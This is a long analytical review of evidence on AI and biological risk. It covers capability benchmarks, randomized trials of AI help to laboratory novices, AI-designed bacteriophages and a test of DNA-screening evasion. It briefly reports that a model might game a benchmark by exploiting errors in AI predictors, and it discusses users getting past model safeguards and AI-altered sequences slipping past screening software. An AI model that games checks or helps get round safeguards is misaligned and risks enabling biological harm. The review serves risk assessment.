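*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this literature and examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Part of the gap is the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. The writer of a multiple-choice question has already noticed and written down the details that matter, but a user in the lab has to do this themselves before a model can help.

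OpenAI's results suggest that the form of a question affects how well a model scores. For the published-protocol test, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions into ones that require a written answer, which it considers harder and more realistic. Astra scored below the expert level on this test, even with refusals counted as correct, but above it on the other three. One of those three involved finding errors in unpublished protocols, where Astra's result is surprising because the task should depend more on experience. Different groups of experts set the levels for these two tests, 19 people for one and 12 for the other, so the pattern may partly reflect which experts took each test.

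A threat pathway has many steps, and a model's score on one type of problem doesn't determine how often a user would get through them all. Suppose a project involves ten hard problems and a model has a 56% chance of solving each. A user who can try only one answer per problem would complete the project 0.3% of the time. If the user can tell when an answer has failed and try up to three independent answers per problem, the chance rises to 41%. The difference comes from the user's time, materials and ability to recognise a failure, which a question set doesn't measure.

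Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that most tests ignore differences in attackers' abilities and the non-biological parts of an attack, and that they check for correct answers instead of uplift. Their set has 1,010 open-ended prompts covering the whole pathway to an attack. In a pilot, 15 experts in biology, biodefence and covert operations rated a model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. This method is much closer to what a risk analyst needs, but it is slow, with each expert rating 200 to 400 answers.

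They also question the common practice of replacing dangerous pathogens with harmless ones in test questions. There may be less public information about laboratory work with a notorious pathogen, but more about its history as a weapon. A model could therefore perform better or worse with a stand-in than with the pathogen itself.

A person using a model may not perform as well as the model does alone. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test, about half the score of the latest models working alone. The novices may have used weaker models, so the gap in scores may overstate how much performance is lost when a person uses a model. Only trials with people can measure that loss.

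### Threats with no answer key

A virologist who writes a test question about a known technique can also supply the correct answer, but nobody can do this for an organism that has never existed. Every expert might be convinced by a model's design for an organism that could not survive, or dismiss a design that would work. Making the organism to find out would be dangerous and could be illegal. According to Hindustan Times, a Microsoft team designed altered DNA sequences to test screening but never made them, after a warning that others might see making them as weapons development.

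OpenAI's highest threshold for biology covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. To test for this, OpenAI now uses harmless tasks in which the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already run. Most of these results are unpublished, so the model cannot have learned them in training.

In one task, Astra received measurements for about half of 411 single changes to a well-studied human protein and had to predict the effects of the rest. Its predictions explained about 40% of the variation, below the warning level of 60%. In another, it ranked how well the surface proteins of three newly found animal viruses would let them enter cells with receptors from 35 mammals. The laboratory used stand-in viruses that could not reproduce. Astra's best score was 0.45, and the warning level was 0.75. It also scored below the warning levels on tasks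 about virus shells and about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

OpenAI argues that predicting small changes to a known protein is easier than open-ended design, so weak results at prediction suggest limited ability at design. This is plausible, but accurate prediction mainly saves trial and error, so a team with a good laboratory and plenty of time could make do with worse predictions. The warning levels are also uncertain. OpenAI set the three newest after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. Nobody has shown whether a model scoring 40% or 60% could help make a new pathogen.

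One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring relied on AI predictions instead of experimental results. The model designed DNA sequences, and other AI models predicted how strongly certain proteins would bind to them. OpenAI concluded that a model might score better by exploiting errors in those predictions, without improving real binding.

Anthropic relies more on comparison with specialists. Its threshold for new weapons is whether a model can replace the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. These teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality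 and feasibility.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had erased the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest evidence from any single test that Mythos 5 might be near the threshold. With three teams on each side, the result is weak evidence about the size of any remaining advantage. If specialism made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so the exercise also does not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Outside graders guessed that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

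Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances of success, and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, released in July, by reasoning that it posed no more risk than Mythos 5. This approach avoids a lot of testing, but any mistake in the Mythos 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5.

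Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that this model probably falls short too, but objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts. It also questions an automated test that compares models with skilled people at designing RNA sequences. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. If so, the model's score may partly reflect its limited resources, which a determined user could increase.

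### Worn-out tests and missing results

A test is saturated when leading models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI examined eight developers' tests and found that the publicly described question sets had all saturated quickly, including ones designed to capture practical skills. Epoch AI doubts that saturation shows much about real risk, since such tests nearly always leave out real-world complications.

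Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test can still rise above 58%, but GPT-5.5 has outscored every expert who took it, so evaluators cannot match a higher score to any human's performance. OpenAI is considering retiring both its tacit-knowledge test and its unpublished-protocol test.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method to estimate how difficult each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks that experts think matter most for real risks, so a flat average on an old test could hide the most concerning progress. Scores on harder tests do not always rise steadily. On SecureBio's World-Class Bio, a set of questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, Astra scored 61.6%, below its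 predecessor's 67.6%.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some material private. Developers may accidentally train on published questions or answers, and attackers could use some results to choose a model. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of their pilot model because it refused so few requests. But secrecy makes outsiders rely on the developer's account. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but the September critique found no published outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

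In a review first posted in December 2024, Peppin and colleagues found that research on AI and biological risk was young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for more rigorous studies. Their conclusion was reasonable given the evidence then, but it cannot settle the question for models released nearly two years later.

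Later work has answered some of their objections. Evaluators now compare models with dozens of experts, watch agents operate biological tools instead of speculating about whether they could, and check predictions against real experiments. Transparency has improved unevenly. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's effort to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities". Evaluators can approach that question for known techniques by giving people a model and watching them work, but for new threats they still depend on stand-in tasks and the opinions of small panels, so the complaint about speculation remains stronger there.

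## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

To measure how much an AI model helps with laboratory work, researchers randomly assign some participants to work with one and others to work without it. If participants could choose, the more confident or scientifically minded might pick the AI model, and they might have done better anyway. In large enough groups, random assignment roughly balances talent, patience and earlier experience. Any gap in the results then comes from the AI model or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how big a gap chance alone would produce.

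The comparison group still gets the internet, because uplift is what AI adds to the tools people already have. Without that access, a trial could not settle whether chatbots help more than search engines. According to Transformer, early sceptics argued that chatbots could not tell a malicious person anything they couldn't find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio answered that getting everything in one reply is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

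### The early planning studies

The first trials judged written plans. RAND, an American think tank, had 36 people with varying expertise plan biological attacks on paper, some with AI models and some with only the internet. It reported in 2024 that AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI's 2024 trial tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and avoided refusals by giving some people in each group a less restricted research version of GPT-4. The model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

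Those models are long out of date, and a sound plan on paper doesn't show that its author could carry it out. According to Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025. But nobody knew then whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do.

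### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Righetti and Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test how much AI helps novices in biology. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

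The participants worked on proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Together, the five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used unrelated materials for each, so the results could not be combined into a dangerous organism. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

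The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the staff who assessed it did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and finalized their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which made it harder to choose a convenient interpretation of the results.

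These are the numbers who succeeded, worked out from the published differences and ratios between the groups.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
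| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. If AI made no difference, a group with AI would do at least this well about three times in four, so the result is no evidence of a benefit. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

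### What nine successes can rule out

The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the trial, is

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 77) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% interval, taken as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −9 to +6 points. This method is crude when there are so few successes, but Hong and colleagues use a better one and get a similar range, from −9.9 to +6.9.

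The trial therefore rules out, at the usual confidence level, a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate on these tasks with these models, which is the size of rise Righetti's main scenario assumes. The trial does not rule out a rise of five points, which would take the success rate from 6.6% to 11.6% and nearly double the number of novices who finish.

Even the ten-point conclusion depends on very few people, because only nine participants in the trial completed the core tasks. If three more people in the AI group had completed them, its success rate would have been 9.1%, and the crude interval would have run from about −6 to +11 points, which would not have ruled out a ten-point rise.

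Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. They chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because only 6.6% of the internet group finished, a standard calculation shows that AI would have had to raise success to about 22%, more than triple the internet rate, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That calculation looks for a difference in either direction, whereas the trial's own test looked only for an improvement and would need a somewhat smaller rise. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a success rate of about 12%.

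### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better at four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If AI had no effect, a gap that large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a gap that would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average.

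This gain may be unreliable for two reasons. Comparing only people who kept attending weakens the protection that random assignment gives, since those who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other. Hong and colleagues also tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23%.

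Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had completed the step, which the paper describes as a positive trend. This count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. A model that allowed for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

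After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

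For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the raw results favor the group without AI. This is because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a good result on one task raises the estimate for the others. That is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the assumption may be wrong for assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse.

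### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

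If AI had no effect, groups this small would still show a gap at least as large as the first-attempt one about a quarter of the time, and at least as large as the final one half the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. Chemical analysis found the protein in samples from only three of the four people who finished with AI and two of the three who finished without it.

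Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal significance tests make little sense for studies like theirs, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to record exactly where participants get stuck and how AI changes what they do. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate alone would not have revealed this error. But observation cannot replace a comparison group, because an observer might see AI get someone past an obstacle without knowing that a ten-minute video would have done the same.

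They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because if most of the comparison group succeeds, AI has little room to improve the results. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, with tasks so hard that almost nobody in either group finished.

### Novices answering written questions

AI helped much more in a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 57 novices worked on questions and computing tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with the internet scored 5.1% and novices who also had AI scored 27.7%, above the expert average. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

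The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they grow faster than the success rate. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This is still a large effect, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

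The assignment was only partly random. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only work in a fixed order. The other 47, who had science and programming experience, usually did one computing task each, with or without AI. Alternating lets the study compare each person with themselves, but ten people is a small sample, however many questions they answered. Zhang and colleagues also could not rule out that some of them secretly used AI when they were supposed to work without it.

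AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed, so some may have overruled correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. The evidence for this is weak, because the figure counts people who did not mention a difficulty, and they were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack.

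### Why the written and physical results differ

The written study and the Active Site trial both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models do not explain the gap. The most common explanation is tacit knowledge, which novices need much more at the bench than on a written test. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

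But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the results for individual tasks don't fit it well. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher, and AI seemed to help with this task. The AI group did no better at assembling DNA, even though that depends more on choosing the right pieces and supplies, which a language model might be expected to help with. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to send in correct ones.

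Joe Torres, who led the trial with Righetti, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the transcripts and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, also found that the models frequently gave bad advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back.

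A specialist would catch many of these mistakes, but a novice may find out only after several days of failed work. Participants with AI seem to have noticed the mistakes, since they became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI also adds less when people already have the information they need. Novices with AI failed to outscore those without it in only one written test, averaging 53% against 58%. In that test, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. The result is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If much of AI's advantage lies in finding and combining information, it will look larger on questions that are hard to answer with a search engine than on tasks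 that good videos already explain.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A written test counts each correct answer, while the main laboratory measure counted only people who completed all three core tasks. When the laboratory trial is scored step by step, its results also suggest that AI helps, though far less than in the written study.

How well people used AI may matter too. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but extra use may still have helped. People who were struggling probably asked more questions, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial benefit.

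### Trials with experts and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that used models released in 2026, or one that measured how much AI helps experienced biologists. The second gap may be more serious, because experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and they already have the manual skills that novices lack.

AI developers have run trials with experts, but only using written exercises. Anthropic reported in 2025 that biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and experts with only the internet scored 0.37, although none of the plans was fully workable. These gains are bigger than those OpenAI found with GPT-4, but the tasks and scoring were different, so it is unclear how much of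 the increase came from better models. The companies also sell the models they tested, although they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

Even the summer 2025 trial mostly tested older models. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before.

### What no ethical trial can show

Researchers cannot responsibly test how many novices succeed at making a dangerous pathogen, so they use proxy tasks. The results apply to a real threat only if the proxy tasks are difficult in similar ways. The Active Site trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so it could not measure whether AI helps people set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real-world equivalent.

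Volunteers also work under limits that an attacker would not face. The 39 sessions came to 156 hours, or about four working weeks, and participants had to promise not to study at home. A determined attacker could keep going for a year, or recruit a friend who had worked in a laboratory. This matters because the risk may come from a few unusually capable and persistent people, while a trial mainly measures how a typical student performs.

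Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the number of participants on how persistent an attacker would be. For an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of having no successes. A 95% chance of at least one would take about 300 people.

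Trials are even less useful for measuring how much AI helps people invent something new. Like people who write test questions, researchers would have no correct answer to score against and no safe way to check a design. A comparison would also require enough participants to succeed.

### Reassurance or a dated snapshot

There are good reasons to find the Active Site result reassuring. Conditions favoured AI, since the participants had some of the strongest models available without safety filters, training in how to use them, and a laboratory they did not have to pay for. A novice working alone would have had a harder time. Forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the trial found no sign of that on the core tasks. The result also gives developers a reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that novices have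 become dangerous.

However, the trial is weak evidence about a model released a year later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, noting that newer tools built for biology make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and that people are likely to get better at using AI. A null result (no clear difference) is also weaker evidence when a trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate.

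If the novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a better language model would change little, and the result might hold for years. But the result could go out of date as soon as AI advice improves if bad advice was a large part of the problem, as the transcripts suggest. For a decision about mid-2025 models and novices, the trial is the best available evidence, and it favours a modest benefit over a dramatic one. It offers much less reassurance about current models and none about experts using AI.

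Repeating the trial with current models would help, but detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% on the same measure with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. Using easier tasks or scoring each step separately would require fewer people, but researchers would learn less about whether a novice could finish the whole job.

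## Laboratory demonstrations and theoretical warnings of new threats

Evidence about threats that nobody has ever produced comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which a skilled team shows that something is possible, and from theoretical warnings, in which scientists reason from known biology about what would happen if somebody made something that does not yet exist. Trials with volunteers are of little use for these threats.

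A team that uses AI to design a working virus proves that it can be done. A failed attempt would prove much less, since another team might succeed with a better model. But one success doesn't show how often the method works, whether less skilled people could repeat it, or whether it would work for a different organism. A demonstration therefore gives risk analysts a reason to add a pathway to their estimate, but they have to find the numbers for it elsewhere. Published demonstrations are also a biased sample, because teams seldom write up projects that produced nothing.

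### Viruses from a genome model

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, announced that they had used AI to write complete virus genomes, and that some of the viruses worked. *Science* published the study on 6 August 2026. The viruses are bacteriophages (phages), which infect bacteria and not people. The team used genome models, biological AI models that learn from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, the models had learned from the genomes of more than two million phages, and the team used one natural phage as a template.

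In *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier says the models produced about 700,000 designs, whereas Scientific American mentions only thousands. Both say the researchers made and tested just under 300 of them (285, according to Schneier) and found that 16 were working viruses.

Of the 285 designs tested, 16 produced working phages, a success rate of 5.6%. With that many tests, the underlying rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The researchers had already selected these designs, so the rate for unselected ones is presumably lower. Evolution may also have contributed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University in New Zealand, notes that half of the working phages had acquired mutations. If those eight would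 have failed without their mutations, the models alone succeeded about 3% of the time.

The 5.6% success rate, though low by engineering standards, shows that the models had learned a great deal about what a phage needs, because a random string of DNA letters of the same length would essentially never produce a virus. Three of the new phages also outcompeted the natural one. CAS, a chemical information service, adds that a mixture of the designed phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. This result matters more than survival alone for assessing how far AI raises the maximum possible harm, because it shows that a model trained on natural genomes can sometimes improve on them, at least by one measure.

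How new the viruses are depends partly on definition. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that they may differ enough from known strains to count as new species. Jasna Rakonjac of Massey University instead describes them as variants of a single phage species, combining natural variation with further variation from the AI models.

The team worked with a small, well-studied phage and laboratory bacteria that do not cause disease, and used models that had not been trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that the researchers had previously shown that leaving out such data can stop a model from generating human pathogens. Thomas Inglesby, who co-wrote the 2014 estimate of laboratory accidents, and his colleague Moritz Hanke called the exclusion of these data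 "commendable" in a commentary in *Science*. They warned that other people could partly undo this safeguard, and that nobody yet knows how easily or how completely. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports their view that nobody should try to generate genomes for pathogens of humans, animals or plants. One of the team's two models, Evo 2, is openly available, so others can use it without the same restraint.

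Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, thinks models that design genomes pose less risk than language models, because a laboratory has to test the genomes one by one and most of them fail. He also doubts that the success rate will rise sharply, because the supply of data is limited. His argument is good when applied to amateurs but weaker for a well-equipped laboratory, which can test a few hundred designs, as the Stanford team did.

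### From phages to human viruses

Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that the study does not show AI can design a pandemic virus. Clarke knew of no work that had used the method to generate human pathogens.

One obstacle is genome size. The template phage has only a little over ten proteins, and CAS expects the number of designs that a laboratory must build to rise steeply as genomes get longer. If a design works only when it contains no fatal error, and such errors are equally likely anywhere along the genome, then a 5.6% success rate at one length would fall to about 0.3% at twice that length and 0.02% at three times. The laboratory would need to build roughly 18, 320 and 5,650 designs, respectively, for each success. But a model that made fatal errors half as often could design genomes twice as long with the same success rate as current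 models.

Designing a phage is a different task from designing a virus that could cause an epidemic. A phage passes the test if it infects bacteria in a dish, where researchers can see the result. To cause an epidemic, a virus has to infect human cells, withstand the immune system and pass from one person to another. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), such traits often depend on several parts of the virus at once and on its host. Researchers cannot test in a dish whether a virus would spread through a population.

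A model can learn to predict a trait only if its training data contain information about that trait. AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists have far more viral sequences than measurements of how viruses behave. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they deposited more than 15 million sequences of the virus in a single repository, but measured how the variants behaved for only a small fraction of them. The existing measurements are often noisy, and laboratories record them in different ways.

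The National Academies committee looked at a type of harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It is one of the few for which researchers have good data linking genetic sequences to the cells the virus enters. Even so, when designers ask a model for a version that enters a chosen type of cell, they cannot expect the first answer to work. They generate many candidates and narrow them down through repeated rounds of testing.

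The committee also doubted that anyone could foresee how a new virus would evolve, because small early changes can have large effects later. This unpredictability would hinder someone who wanted a particular outcome, but it offers less protection against accidents or someone who would accept any harmful outcome.

Experts do not yet know whether a genome model would need data on a particular human virus to reproduce it, or could extrapolate from viruses in general. Scientific American notes that extrapolation would be harder to guard against. If models can do it, leaving human viruses out of the training data would protect less than it appears to.

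### A test of DNA screening

In the other well-known demonstration, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to alter the sequences of proteins of concern and tested whether the synthesis screening software used by DNA suppliers would still recognise them. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team sent its sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated their software, each version missed only a few per cent.

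The team did not make any of the designs as working toxins. It used another AI model to predict whether the altered proteins would fold into the right shape, but a protein can have the right shape and still not work. Suppose updated software misses 30 of 1,000 altered sequences, or 3%. All 30 would be dangerous if every altered protein worked, but only three would be if one in ten worked and the software missed working and nonworking versions at the same rate. The study's data cannot distinguish between these cases, and testing which is right would involve making toxins.

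Live Science reported the finding as proof that AI can get around the measures that stop people from ordering toxic molecules. AI did get around the screening software, but the study did not establish that the molecules would be toxic. The detection rate after the update describes only how four programs handled one team's sequences, and better design models may produce sequences that are harder to recognise. The Frontier Model Forum concludes from recent tests that screening methods have to keep adapting.

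The study is unusual because the flaw it found was largely repaired before it was made public. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer describes a confidential project that began in late 2023. It took its method from cybersecurity, where researchers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The team worked with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and delayed publication until most of the affected parties had adopted the new software.

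Microsoft then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the people it consulted wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. As a compromise, it sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard. Scientists who want the sensitive material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave the non-profit an endowment to run the system permanently, and arranged for material to be released once it is no longer dangerous. Independent scientists approved by the committee can therefore check the results, which they usually cannot do with developers' internal biology tests.

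### How the 2025 judgements have held up

The National Academies committee had considered both possibilities a few months before the studies became public. It judged what biological AI models could do at three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Judgement in 2025 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules such as toxins | Already possible, and the results might evade screening, but the harm would probably be local | Screening software missed some altered sequences; the study did not test whether the proteins worked |
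| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Models might predict very specific features, but data were too scarce for more | In OpenAI's prediction tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed below the warning levels |
| Designing a virus from scratch | No available model could do it, and no suitable training data were known | Models wrote 16 working phages, starting from a natural template |

The first judgement has held up well. The evidence on the second is limited because OpenAI tested a general language model on a few harmless tasks. A specialised biological model might do better.

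The phages make the third judgement out of date only if "designing from scratch" is defined more loosely than the committee defined it. The committee described it as design without an existing example to work from, and the Stanford team had an example. García Ojalvo, who uses the looser sense, thinks the study shows that AI can design a complete working genome from scratch. The committee's formal conclusion was narrower, covering only agents that could spread and cause an epidemic, and no published result contradicts it.

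Part of the committee's reasoning needs revising. It argued that sequences alone would not be enough to train a model to design new viral pathogens, because the model would also need data on which sequences produce which traits. Yet the genome models, trained on sequences, produced genomes for working phages. This is probably because natural genomes come from viruses that could reproduce, so their sequences carry information about what works. They carry far less information about how ill a virus makes people or how easily it spreads. Missing data may therefore be a weaker barrier to designing a virus that functions than to designing one that is dangerous in a chosen way.

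The committee also named four developments that would be cause for concern: models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease, AI design of complete infectious agents that can replicate, designs that need very little laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. The phage study partly meets the second, although its viruses infect only bacteria. About 94% of the designs the team tested did not work, which is evidence that AI designs still needed substantial laboratory testing.

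The National Academies had raised the possibility that AI agents might one day weaken another barrier, the expertise that a malicious user of biological models needs. In June 2026 RAND published a first check, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, in which Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage the initial steps of choosing and operating biological tools. They concluded that this could lower the expertise a user needs, and called for tests of whether agents can also design things. SecureBio's earlier tests had gone further in one respect, because its agents rebuilt published biological models from the scientific papers with much of the original performance.

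That ability is also relevant to the Stanford team's main precaution. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that agents may help people restore abilities that developers deliberately left out of a biological model. So far this is a concern about what agents may become able to do, not a report that anyone has used one this way to make a dangerous design.

Even an agent that runs a genome model perfectly cannot supply measurements that no laboratory has made, and someone must still build and test its designs. The committee thought physical production remained a serious bottleneck whatever the software could do. On present evidence, agents give more people access to the design abilities that biological models already have. The design tests that Lee and colleagues want are needed to show whether agents also extend those abilities.

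### Bacteria that nobody has made

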